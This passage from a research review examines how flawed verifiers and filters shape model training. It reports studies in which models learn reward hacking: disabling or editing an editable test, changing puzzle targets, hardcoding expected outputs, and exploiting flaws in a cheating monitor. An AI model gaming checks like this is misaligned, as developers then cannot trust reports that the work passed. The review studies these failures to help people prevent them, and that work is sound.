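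The DeepSeek result is more informative than the Llama result because its runs had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. In the Llama runs, an increase of four points would have gone undetected about 63% of the time. The longer runs also used the same 250 tasks, so they don't show how the errors would develop on other problems.

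All three models are small by current standards, the tasks need only a few lines of code, and the false positives were ordinary mistakes rather than exploits. A larger model working on a long task has more opportunities to find an exploit, and we can learn little from this experiment about the effect of a weak filter in that case.

### Larger models and real software

Two other studies trained larger models to fix bugs in real software, also with online reinforcement learning. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the program's code, and its patch (a proposed code change) earns a reward if it passes hidden tests.

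Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used a nine-billion-parameter model and 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection built from open-source projects. They had already removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct patches, but at least 26% of the distinct patches that passed were still wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a test run showed that it broke something that had worked before, so the true share may be higher.

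They turned these test runs into 493 new tests for 143 of the tasks and trained the model again with three seeds, this time using the old and new tests together. The reward on the 143 tasks fell by about 13 points. Nearly all of that drop came from stricter grading, since the reward fell by about as much when the researchers applied the new tests to patches from the earlier models. In the two seeds that allowed this comparison, training on the new tests raised the pass rate on them by only 0.4 and 1.8 points.

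Scores on two held-out benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, less than the usual variation between seeds. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a drop in such patches could not have shown up in the scores. Reducing false rejections in the training tasks had a clearer effect, with models scoring 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than models trained on the same number of original tasks.

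Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Arctic-SWE*, 2026) did find a benefit from stronger tests. They collected 4,889 tasks on which a plausible but wrong patch had earned full reward, and strengthened the tests to reject such patches. They then trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter model on the same tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, the model trained with the new tests reached 59.1% after 200 steps, while the other did not get above 55.5% in 350 steps.

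These results may differ largely because the share of tasks with weak tests differed. In the set that Liu and colleagues used, a wrong patch could pass on every task. In the MBPP experiment, only 31% of the training tasks had a measured leak. Zhang and colleagues added tests to 28% of their tasks, and the new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing patches. Stronger tests may improve a model only if weak ones affect a large part of its training. The evidence for a benefit is limited, because Liu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons with a single seed. Chance could account for part of the benefit they measured, since scores on most of the same benchmark varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one to two points in the study of the nine-billion-parameter model.

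## Countdown-Code: removing every cheating example before training

An exploit that works on every task may spread more easily than the ordinary mistakes in the MBPP experiment. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small task that makes cheating easy to do and detect. They fine-tuned models on solutions that had passed a weak filter, including a few that cheated, and then continued with online reinforcement learning. They also ran the same training after removing every cheating solution.

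### A puzzle with an editable test

The task comes from the number game Countdown. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and has to reach the target with basic arithmetic, using each number exactly once. For example, with 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 7, 3 × 5 − 8 is a solution. The model receives the puzzle as two short Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the test. The model returns both files and can change anything in them, so it can cheat by making the puzzle easier or disabling the test.

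A solution passes if the returned test accepts it. The researchers also check each answer against the original puzzle, and count a solution as cheating if it passes but doesn't solve that puzzle. This label is exact and takes almost no effort to produce, unlike the labels in the MBPP experiment.

For the fine-tuning data, the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, a reasoning model made by OpenAI, and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 187 of these, or 1.2%, were cheats. o4-mini had not been asked to cheat, but sometimes did when it could not find an answer. Cheats this rare are easy to miss, since someone checking solutions at random would need to check about 250 for a 95% chance of finding even one.

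After fine-tuning, the models were trained with GRPO on up to 4,000 new puzzles. They earned a reward for passing the editable test and for following the required format, but not for solving the original puzzle.

### From almost no cheating to 96%

The researchers used eight open Qwen and Llama models with three to eight billion parameters. When they skipped the fine-tuning and used only reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though cheating would have earned them the same reward.

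Fine-tuning on the filtered solutions changed this. Immediately afterwards the models still almost never cheated, but during reinforcement learning the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B climbed to between 80% and 90%. In the final evaluation both rates exceeded 96%, although the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 85% with ordinary random sampling instead of always picking the most likely next word. Both models also solved fewer puzzles without cheating than they had earlier in training.

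A likely reason is that solving puzzles honestly requires a new search for each one, while disabling the test works on all of them. GRPO also gives extra weight to a cheat when every other attempt in its group fails.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports similar growth from a much higher starting share of cheats. In one experiment, cheats made up 56.2% of the accepted solutions after fine-tuning and 97.8% after a short GRPO run. The share of solutions that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The direction was the same in all five seeds, and a second fine-tuning mixture led to a similar collapse.

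Cheating stayed near zero throughout in one Countdown model, Llama-3.1-8B, and below 20% in two others, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that model size, architecture and earlier training all matter, but their experiment can't separate these factors. They trained the larger models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and the smaller ones by updating all weights. Model families also differed in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, where fine-tuning on examples of cheating made OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models cheat on new coding problems much more readily than it did Qwen 3 models.

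The cheating examples may also have taught the model which exploit to use. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost exclusively by disabling the test, one of the methods o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. But the two models also differ in size, so the fine-tuning data may not be the only reason their exploits differed.

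### The number of cheats and their share

The models that resisted may have seen too few cheats. To test this, the researchers built fine-tuning sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and trained three models of about three billion parameters each on every set. The original data contained only about 187 cheats, so the 400 in the 20% set must include repeats or additional samples.

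| Cheating rate reached in reinforcement learning | 5% cheats | 10% and 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

In all three models, cheating rose more slowly when cheats made up 5% of the training examples than when they made up a larger share. The Llama result also suggests that the share of cheats matters more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% after training on about 187 cheats among 15,599 solutions, but reached about 80% after training on 100 cheats among 2,000. The smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions, which may have made the model worse at the puzzles and more likely to cheat.

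The comparison lacks a set of 2,000 examples with no cheats, which would help in interpreting the Qwen2.5-3B result. This model reached a cheating rate of about 60% when it went straight to reinforcement learning, but only 19% when it was first fine-tuned on data with 5% cheats. The honest examples apparently did more to discourage cheating than the cheats did to encourage it. The harm from a given share of false positives therefore depends on what the model would have learned without the data.

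### Cheating on other programming tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. A language model checked each program that passed the visible tests for cheating, such as copying expected outputs into the code.

The share of cheats among passing programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before this training to 41% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from the website LeetCode, the final rates were 10% to 14%.

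The judge agreed with human reviewers on 75% to 96% of the HumanEval programs, depending on the model, so the exact rates are uncertain. The instructions also closely resembled those in the puzzle task and again asked for both files. Still, the models had learned to tamper with files in the puzzle task but copied test outputs on HumanEval, so they had learned something more general than a single trick. Hidden tests would probably catch most of the copied answers, but they do not address the models' tendency to cheat.

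### Cleaning the data or penalising the model

To remove the cheating examples, the researchers checked every solution in the fine-tuning set against its original puzzle and dropped those that failed. This reduced the share of false positives to zero, and because the check is exact, it rejected no honest solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the cleaned data and ran the same reinforcement learning with the same editable test.

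With every cheating example removed, cheating stayed near zero for the whole run, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any condition. When fewer than 200 cheating examples were left in the training data, the model cheated on nearly every puzzle. This rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause of the earlier cheating.

The researchers compared this with three remedies applied during reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning on the contaminated data. The first cut the reward for a cheating solution from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the version. The second added a warning to the prompt not to tamper with the test. The third, from *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), was to ask the model to cheat during training and drop the request afterwards, so that the model learns to cheat only when asked.

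| Remedy | What the developer has to know | Honest success |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cheats before fine-tuning | Which fine-tuning solutions are cheats | About 78% |
| Penalty | Which samples are cheats, throughout reinforcement learning | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Mild warning | Roughly which tampering to forbid | About 40% |
| Strict warning | Roughly which tampering to forbid | Falls to zero |
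| Request to cheat during training | How the exploit works | Falls early, then partly recovers |

All of the penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked better. Even the largest left a cheat with a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure received none. In a group where every honest attempt fails, training would still reinforce the cheat, which may be why the penalty did not eliminate cheating. The penalty's effect carried over to other tasks, lowering Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

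Khalifa and colleagues argue that cleaning the data requires knowing exactly which answers are correct, but only once, while the penalty requires only a program that detects changed files, which must run on every sample. This difference matters less in their task because a solution can cheat only by changing the puzzle or the test, so the program that detects changed files could also have cleaned the fine-tuning data. On other tasks, a solution can pass weak tests without changing any files, so both remedies need a better way to check correctness.

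The cleaned data also doesn't protect against exploits that a model finds on its own. Reinforcement learning still rewarded cheating, but Qwen2.5-7B did not discover how to cheat. The two models that learned to cheat without any examples might well have done so after clean fine-tuning too, but the researchers tested this remedy only on Qwen2.5-7B.

Once a model has started to cheat, removing its cheating examples from training may not be enough. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) compared penalizing samples that a monitor flagged with dropping them, or screening, during online reinforcement learning. Penalties reduced cheating more, regardless of the monitor's accuracy. But with less accurate monitors, they also harmed coding performance more than screening did, presumably because they punished honest solutions that screening would only have discarded. The model sometimes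 learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda also stress that comparing remedies requires several seeds. Khalifa and colleagues do not report how their results vary between seeds, so the ranking of their remedies is less certain than the large effect of removing the cheats.

### From a teacher's solutions to a model's own

Qwen2.5-7B learned the exploit through distillation, which means training on another model's solutions, in this case o4-mini's. In self-training, its own early samples would probably have contained almost no cheats, so a filter would have had little to remove. Qwen2.5-3B is closer to the self-training case because it found an exploit by itself, but the researchers did not fine-tune it on its own filtered samples.

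A model that rarely cheats can still produce a training set with more than 1.2% cheats. Suppose it solves a hard task honestly on 5% of attempts and cheats on 0.1%. If the filter accepts both, about 2% of the accepted solutions are cheats. If the model solves the task honestly on 40% of attempts, the share is only about 0.25%. If the model tends to cheat when it is stuck, as o4-mini did, drawing more samples on hard problems will add more cheats to the training set.

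How developers draw the samples also affects whether a model learns to cheat. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini sometimes began to game their tasks, without further training, after repeatedly reflecting on earlier attempts within one conversation. GPT-4o-mini was also more likely to learn to game the tasks when expert iteration, a form of self-training, included this reflection.

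The model almost never cheated right after fine-tuning, so a developer who tested it then would have seen nothing wrong. This is a warning for self-training too. The experiment doesn't show whether more rounds of filtered fine-tuning would bring out the cheating as reinforcement learning did, but developers often use the two methods one after the other.

### When every accepted solution is honest

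Removing all cheating examples worked in Countdown-Code, but it does not always prevent a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) raised a model's cheating rate by fine-tuning it on its own solutions, none of which involved cheating.

GPT-4o-mini received programming problems with a list of tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which counted as cheating. When solutions were sampled, the prompt included an added instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and the model cheated 28% of the time.

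They drew ten solutions per problem and used a language model to judge which ones were cheats. For each problem with any honest solutions, they kept one at random, which left 146 examples. Azarbal checked many of these by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed.

The model then trained on these examples with identical solutions but one of two versions of the prompts. When the prompts still contained the instruction, the model cheated less on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers deleted the instruction, a step they call recontextualization, the model cheated significantly more than before training.

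The authors attribute this to the filter judging only the final programs, while the model also trained on the reasoning before them. In the accepted solutions, 50% of the rationales mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In several, the model considered adding a special case before settling on an honest program. With the instruction deleted, the model learned to think about the tests without being told to. On new problems, such thoughts sometimes led to cheating, and no filter removed those cases.

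Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait by training on outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. In a typical example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a model instructed to love cats writes number sequences, and a second model trained on them starts to favour cats too. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the effect to LoRA training, so the effect may not be general. If it is, it could matter for self-training, where a model trains on its own samples. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a preference for owls through filtered number sequences, training a fresh copy of the same base model each time, and still found traces of the preference in a tenth-generation model.

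To test this explanation, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. When the instruction was deleted, GPT-4o cheated more than it had before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training, cheated less. Every model still cheated more than when the instruction was kept. Subliminal learning alone should not carry over to different models, so the content of the reasoning probably matters. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where subliminal learning may have contributed.

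Readers of the post questioned whether the labels were perfect. Azarbal pointed to the manual checks and to an earlier multiple-choice version of the experiment, which showed the same effect without a judge. But the labels covered only cheating, not correctness. One of ten randomly chosen examples in the post is a program that should count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns zero for the list 1, 0, which needs one swap. The accepted set therefore still contained false positives in this report's sense, though honest mistakes like this are unlikely to explain the rise in cheating.

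Another reader suspected that the filter had mostly removed problems on which cheating comes naturally, leaving those where the model talks about cheating but has little reason to do it. Drawing ten solutions per problem reduces this effect, because a problem drops out only if all ten cheat. Several readers proposed a more direct test, training on the programs without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. Another point raised in the comments under the post was that the filter makes training differ from testing, because it removes every cheating response from the training data but none during the test.

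The authors had confirmed the effect only on this one task and its multiple-choice version, and they thought it was almost certainly not why leading models cheat. But developers do something similar when they sample with a special prompt and delete it before training, as STaR did with its hints.

Changing the prompt in the opposite direction can reduce the harm from cheating examples. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on programs that cheated, adding an instruction to the prompt that only the provided tests mattered. When they then removed the instruction, the model solved more problems correctly than before training for two of the four versions of the instruction. Training only on false positives under one prompt therefore did less damage than training on honest solutions under another.

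The method is less dependable in reinforcement learning, where Wong and colleagues found that it gave modest protection and that results varied widely between runs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach, labelling training examples by how they were evaluated so that the model can learn to associate weak feedback with one label and good behaviour with another. Its two experiments are deliberately small and offer only initial evidence that such labels can steer a model.

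## Verified Self-Improvement: recomputing the arithmetic in each solution

When a filter checks only the finished program or the final answer, the model still trains on the reasoning before it. In mathematics, a program can check part of that reasoning by recomputing the equations in worked solutions. In March 2026, a researcher published a test of Verified Self-Improvement, a filter that does this. The experiment used self-training, not online reinforcement learning, so it bears more directly on acceptance filters than most of the evidence above.

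The model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a four-billion-parameter model that writes long reasoning before it answers. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numeric answers. In each of five rounds, the model wrote solutions, the filter selected some of them, and the researcher fine-tuned the model on the selection.

### Four checks in a row

The first check compares the final answer with the answer key, as in STaR. The second finds equations in the text and recomputes them with SymPy, a computer algebra library. The third compares values across steps, since a total of 45 in one step should not become 50 in the next. The fourth applies simple constraints suited to word problems, the kind that would reject a negative number of apples.

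One of the paper's sample solutions gives 9 × 5 as 50. An answer check looks only at the final number, so it can still accept the solution if a later mistake cancels the error or the solution never uses the 50. The arithmetic check finds the equation, computes 45 and marks the step as wrong. To pass this check, a solution needs at least 80% of its equations to be correct. If this is the only wrong equation, a solution with four equations scores 75% and fails, while one with five scores 80% and is accepted unless a later check catches the mistake.

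The program misses arithmetic written in words, such as "five times three", and long derivations that run over several lines. A solution with no equations that the program can read passes the arithmetic check automatically. This rule protects good solutions from rejection but lets errors through.

### A smaller training set and a better model

In the first round, the model wrote eight solutions for each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, or 59,784 in total. The answer check accepted 46,836 of them and the full filter accepted 30,983, so the extra checks rejected 34% of the solutions with right answers. The researcher compared the full filter with three alternatives, including majority voting, which needs no answer key and accepts the solutions that agree with the model's most common answer to a problem.

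| Filter | Accepted in round one | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.2% |
| Majority voting | about 80% | 85.1% |
| Answer check | 78% | 85.8% |
| All four checks | 52% | 91.0% |

The model's accuracy before training was 80.5%, so the full filter raised it about twice as much as the answer check did, with a third less data in the first round. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, chance would rarely produce a gap of five points, but it could easily produce the 0.7-point gap between the answer check and majority voting. Accuracy also rose by 5.7 points on MATH-500, a harder benchmark, so the improvement was not limited to GSM8K.

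These results are a good reason to use the filter, but they don't show why it worked. The researcher's explanation is that the rejected solutions were lucky guesses, with right answers but flawed reasoning, and that a model trained on them copies the flaws. Removing a random third of the solutions with right answers, or the longest third, would have helped test this explanation, but none of the comparison conditions did either.

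### Were the rejected solutions lucky guesses?

The counts from the first round make it unlikely that every rejected solution with a right answer got there by luck. The extra checks rejected 15,853 such solutions, while 12,948 solutions had wrong answers. If all the rejected solutions had been lucky, flawed reasoning would have led to the right number at least 55% of the time, which is hard to believe for problems that aren't multiple choice.

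Many of the rejected solutions probably contained a mistake that did not affect the answer, or no mistake. A reasoning model may miscalculate, notice the error and correct it, and a program that recomputes every equation would still count the first attempt as wrong. A check on values can also flag correct solutions, because quantities in word problems change when someone buys or eats something.

The researcher read 100 rejected solutions with right answers to estimate how often the filter was wrong. The table below gives these estimates and shows how the three training conditions affected the equations in the model's right-answer solutions. Its last row is calculated from the others.

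| | No filter | Answer check | All four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-answer solutions | 38,200 | 48,500 | 52,100 |
| Without readable equations | 28.7% | 20.9% | 11.6% |
| Mean equations per solution | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Failed the arithmetic check | 21.2% | 15.3% | 9.1% |
| Estimated false rejections | 3.5% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Failures among solutions with readable equations | 29.7% | 19.3% | 10.3% |

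The estimates of false rejections are hard to interpret. The 1.8% figure cannot simply be the fraction of the 100 solutions read that turned out to be sound, because that would be a whole percentage. If it is a fraction of all solutions with right answers, then about one in five of the 9.1% that failed the arithmetic check were rejected by mistake, and the other two columns give similar results. If it is instead an adjusted fraction of the rejected solutions, almost all the rejections were correct.

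The arithmetic check also accounts for only part of the 34%. It rejected at most 21.2% of right-answer solutions in any column, so unless the untrained model's rate was higher, more than a third of the first-round rejections came from the checks on values and constraints. Those checks use cruder rules than recomputing an equation, and they most need an audit of their own.

A variant of the experiment suggests that the rejected solutions were not obviously worse. The researcher also used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the accepted solution in pairs of accepted and rejected ones. Before this training, the model favoured the accepted solution in 46% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, it did so in 63%. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 91.2%, almost the same as without the extra training.

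### Better arithmetic or easier equations

After training with the full filter, fewer right-answer solutions failed the arithmetic check, probably because the model made fewer arithmetic errors. Leaving out equations would have guaranteed a pass, but that did not cause the drop. Solutions without readable equations were about half as common as after training with the answer check alone, and the failure rate also fell among solutions with equations.

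But the model also wrote more equations, which makes the check easier to pass. At an average of 4.4 equations, a single mistake would often get a solution rejected under the 80% rule, but at 5.8 it usually would not. A model could therefore raise its pass rate by adding trivial correct steps around a wrong one. The table doesn't show whether this happened. Counting the wrong equations in each solution would help to find out, because adding correct equations cannot lower that count.

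The wording of the solutions is some evidence that they don't follow a fixed template. Self-BLEU, which measures how much texts repeat one another's phrases, rose from 0.30 to 0.35 over the five rounds with the full filter. With the answer check it rose from 0.31 to 0.41, and without a filter it doubled to 0.64.

The experiment also limited the length of the model's output, which may explain part of the gain. A solution that reaches the limit has no final answer and counts as wrong. Every filter that requires an answer removes these solutions, so the model learns to finish within the limit, and its accuracy can rise without any improvement in reasoning. Without a filter, the model also trains on the unfinished solutions. The full filter may favour short solutions even more, because a longer solution contains more values that could fail the consistency rules.

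Thinking models are especially likely to hit such limits. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) found that Qwen3-8B used an average of 2,881 tokens (word pieces) per solution on MATH-500 with thinking switched on, compared with 696 with it off. GSM8K is easier and probably needs fewer. Retesting the trained models with a much higher limit would show how much of the gain came from finishing within the original limit.

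Even a plain answer check can favor shorter solutions as well as correct ones. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuning on 1,000 collected solutions with fine-tuning on only the 421 that had right answers. The standard deviation of solution length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set but only 8,300 in the filtered set, because the filter had mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. The model trained on the full set did better on two competition benchmarks, scoring 50.0% against 43.3% and 53.3% against 33.3%. Each benchmark has only 30 problems and the filtered set was less than half the size of the full set, so this is weak evidence for keeping wrong answers.

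### Checking reasoning that contains no equations

Recomputing equations can only check solutions that contain them. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to legal and biomedical questions by translating each step of a rationale into formal logic. A solver then tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. For example, "Charlie was born in 2005" implies that he is at most 18 in 2023 only when combined with a rule relating age to year of birth.

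VeriCoT accepts a rationale only if every step follows. A step fails if it contradicts earlier steps, if no premise supports it, or if the system cannot translate it. Verified Self-Improvement accepts steps it cannot parse, while VeriCoT rejects them, and one choice has a much larger downside than the other. The table counts solutions with wrong final answers as bad, and its two middle acceptance rates are calculated from the published results.

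| | ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | BioASQ (biomedicine) | SARA (tax law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers before filtering | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Right-answer solutions accepted | 56.1% | 26.2% | 16.5% |
| Wrong-answer solutions accepted | 11.2% | 21.5% | 10.0% |
| Right answers after filtering | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |

On the logic puzzles, the filter cut the share of wrong answers from about 24% to 6%. On the biomedical questions, it accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, discarding three-quarters of the right ones while gaining three points. One weakness is that a wrong step can pass if the language model supplies a false premise that supports it. Feng and colleagues use a second model call to judge the premises, and this call rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable.

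They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on verified rationales and on preference pairs built from the checker's verdicts. This raised the proportion of logically consistent rationales by a relative 18%, while accuracy stayed level or improved. Because the checker both selected the training data and measured consistency, the gain may partly reflect learning to satisfy the checker, as with the rising pass rate on GSM8K. Accuracy is a more independent measure, and it improved less clearly.

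A simpler rule is to compare the reasoning with the answer. *ReThinker* (2026), a system for scientific questions, drops fine-tuning examples in which the two contradict, and also filters for correctness, format and failed tool calls. The comparison can catch a right answer that the reasoning does not support, but not reasoning that is wrong throughout yet consistent with its answer.

### Agreement between samples

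Majority voting checks consistency between solutions instead of within one. If a model reaches the same answer by several routes, that answer is more likely to be right, because random mistakes tend to produce different numbers. The method also works on problems without an answer key. In the GSM8K experiment, it did almost as well as the answer check, although it accepted about 80% of the samples when only 78% were right, so it must have accepted some wrong solutions.

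Developers can also combine agreement among attempts with an answer key. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* treats this agreement as a sign that a right answer came from reliable reasoning and not a lucky guess. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) uses the combination to screen model-written problems before reinforcement learning. The model writes a target answer along with each problem, and the filter drops the problem if most fresh attempts disagree with that answer. This worked better than screening by agreement among the attempts alone.

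Voting fails when the model repeatedly makes the same error. If the most common answer to a problem is wrong, the filter accepts every solution with that answer and rejects every correct one. Drawing more samples makes this outcome more certain.

An April 2026 estimate of such errors by Wang and Zhu cannot serve as an error rate for majority voting. They cut off solutions at various points, had the model continue each one eight times, and looked for problems on which at least six continuations agreed. They counted 63 of the 2,912 high-agreement cases, or 2.2%, as wrong. But their formula for agreement counts only continuations that reach the correct answer, so a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times would score zero.

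A smaller test in the same paper did record the raw answers. On MATH-500, two of the 17 problems that the model got wrong had at least six matching continuations. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, four of the ten problems it got wrong did, and on one of them all eight continuations agreed. Even if all 40 GPQA problems that the model could solve had passed the same threshold, 9% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. The samples are small, and the continuations shared the first tenth of a solution, which may have made them agree more than fresh attempts would.

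### Wrong votes in training

Wrong votes often do less damage in training than these figures suggest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied majority voting in online reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each training step combines the updates from a whole batch of problems, and at usual batch sizes a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

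Random errors shrink the GRPO update without changing its direction. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let each reward be flipped with probability e. The expected reward is then (1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e)r. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant e and leaves the update multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the update is 40% as large. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the update keeps its direction at this rate, but it did not when they flipped the same number of rewards by a shared rule, marking the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

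Self-training does not subtract an average, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly. But the difference between scattered and shared errors also matters for rule-based filters. If an arithmetic checker rejects sound solutions because of how they write equations, it makes the same mistake on every problem, and training pushes the model towards the style the checker accepts. This could happen even if the checker's rate of false rejections is low.

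Errors that at first differ between attempts can also become shared as online training continues. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement drives a model towards its most likely answer, whether or not it is right. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement on competition problems rose much faster when the reward was based on voting than when it was based on correct answers, but accuracy did not rise with it. In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model learned to answer 0 to every science question. On one problem its reasoning correctly arrived at 68.4 grams of sugar, but it still answered 0 and received full reward because all its attempts agreed. A filter that compares the reasoning with the answer would have rejected that solution.

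Answers are less likely to agree by accident when the question is rephrased. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared answers across rephrased questions during online training. The accuracy of the model's votes stayed stable, whereas it fell sharply under plain majority voting. But a model that answers 0 to every question would still pass this check.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) filtered questions and answers that a small Gemma 4 model had written. It kept an example only if the model reached the same answer in a new conversation and again after rewording the question. This raised the trained model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.7% to 45.4%. The score rose further, to 47.7%, when questions that the model already answered reliably were also dropped.

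Sick and colleagues' main method gives the answer to a teacher copy of the model, which then guides the student's own attempts, so a wrong answer does less harm than in ordinary fine-tuning. When they switched off the filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, the score fell by 1.9 points with the teacher and 5.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning, which left the model below its starting level. They acknowledge that their filter measures consistency, not correctness, so an error that the model repeats in every conversation and wording still enters the training set.

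## Process reward models: scoring each step of a solution

A process reward model is a language model trained to read a problem and part of a solution and estimate whether each step is right. A program can recompute 9 × 5, but it can't check whether the problem required multiplication, which a process reward model is also meant to judge. Because the steps don't have to be written as equations or formal logic, the reward model can score any written reasoning. But it makes mistakes, and another model trained on its scores can learn to exploit those mistakes.

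### Training on step labels

A process reward model learns from solutions with labelled steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, collected such labels for GSM8K, the school-level word problems from the previous section. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing that step. Steps before the mistake counted as "correct", and the faulty step and everything after it as "incorrect". This gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers then trained a language model to predict the label after each step.

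An outcome reward model needs only an answer key. Every step of a solution gets the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. Sound steps in a failed solution are therefore labeled incorrect, and a wrong step is labeled correct if the solution still reaches the right answer. Over many solutions these errors can partly cancel out, because sound steps lead to right answers more often than wrong steps do.

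### One decision from many scores

A filter has to accept or reject the whole solution, so developers need a rule for combining the step scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right. Another common rule gives the solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, and a third averages the step scores.

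The rules can disagree, as in this example of a filter that accepts solutions scoring above 0.5.

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 steps at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| B | 10 steps at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| C | 19 steps at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

All three rules accept A. The product rejects B because B has more steps, even though each of them scores higher than the steps in A. The average accepts C and ranks it first, although one of its steps is almost certainly wrong. Like the 80% rule in Verified Self-Improvement, the average can let trivial correct steps make up for a wrong one. The minimum avoids both problems, but a long solution still gives the scorer more chances to reject a sound step by mistake.

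The rule for combining step scores also has to fit the way the steps were labelled. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first mistake as incorrect, so the score after the last step already covers the whole solution. Multiplying the step scores would count one mistake several times.

### Step labels and answer labels in self-training

Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, a form of self-training, so their results apply directly to acceptance filters. They compared three ways of selecting solutions from a 70-billion-parameter language model. The first was the answer check from STaR. The second used an outcome reward model to pick the best of 96 solutions to each problem. The third built each solution one step at a time, using a process reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 96 candidates for each step until the language model gave an answer. With each method, they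 fine-tuned the language model on the selected solutions and repeated the process for up to five rounds.

People then read 200 solutions with correct answers from each system and marked wrong steps to find errors that an answer check misses. In this report, a system's false-positive share is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

According to the paper's summary, this share fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Both figures are in its results, but they come from very different systems. The 14.0% is for PaLM-540B, an earlier model that other researchers had prompted with a few worked examples. The 3.4% is for the 70-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on human-written solutions and further training with the outcome reward model, which also chose among 96 solutions at test time. That reward model learned from final answers alone. The corresponding system with step labels reached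 3.8%, so the fall is not evidence that step labels work better than answer labels.

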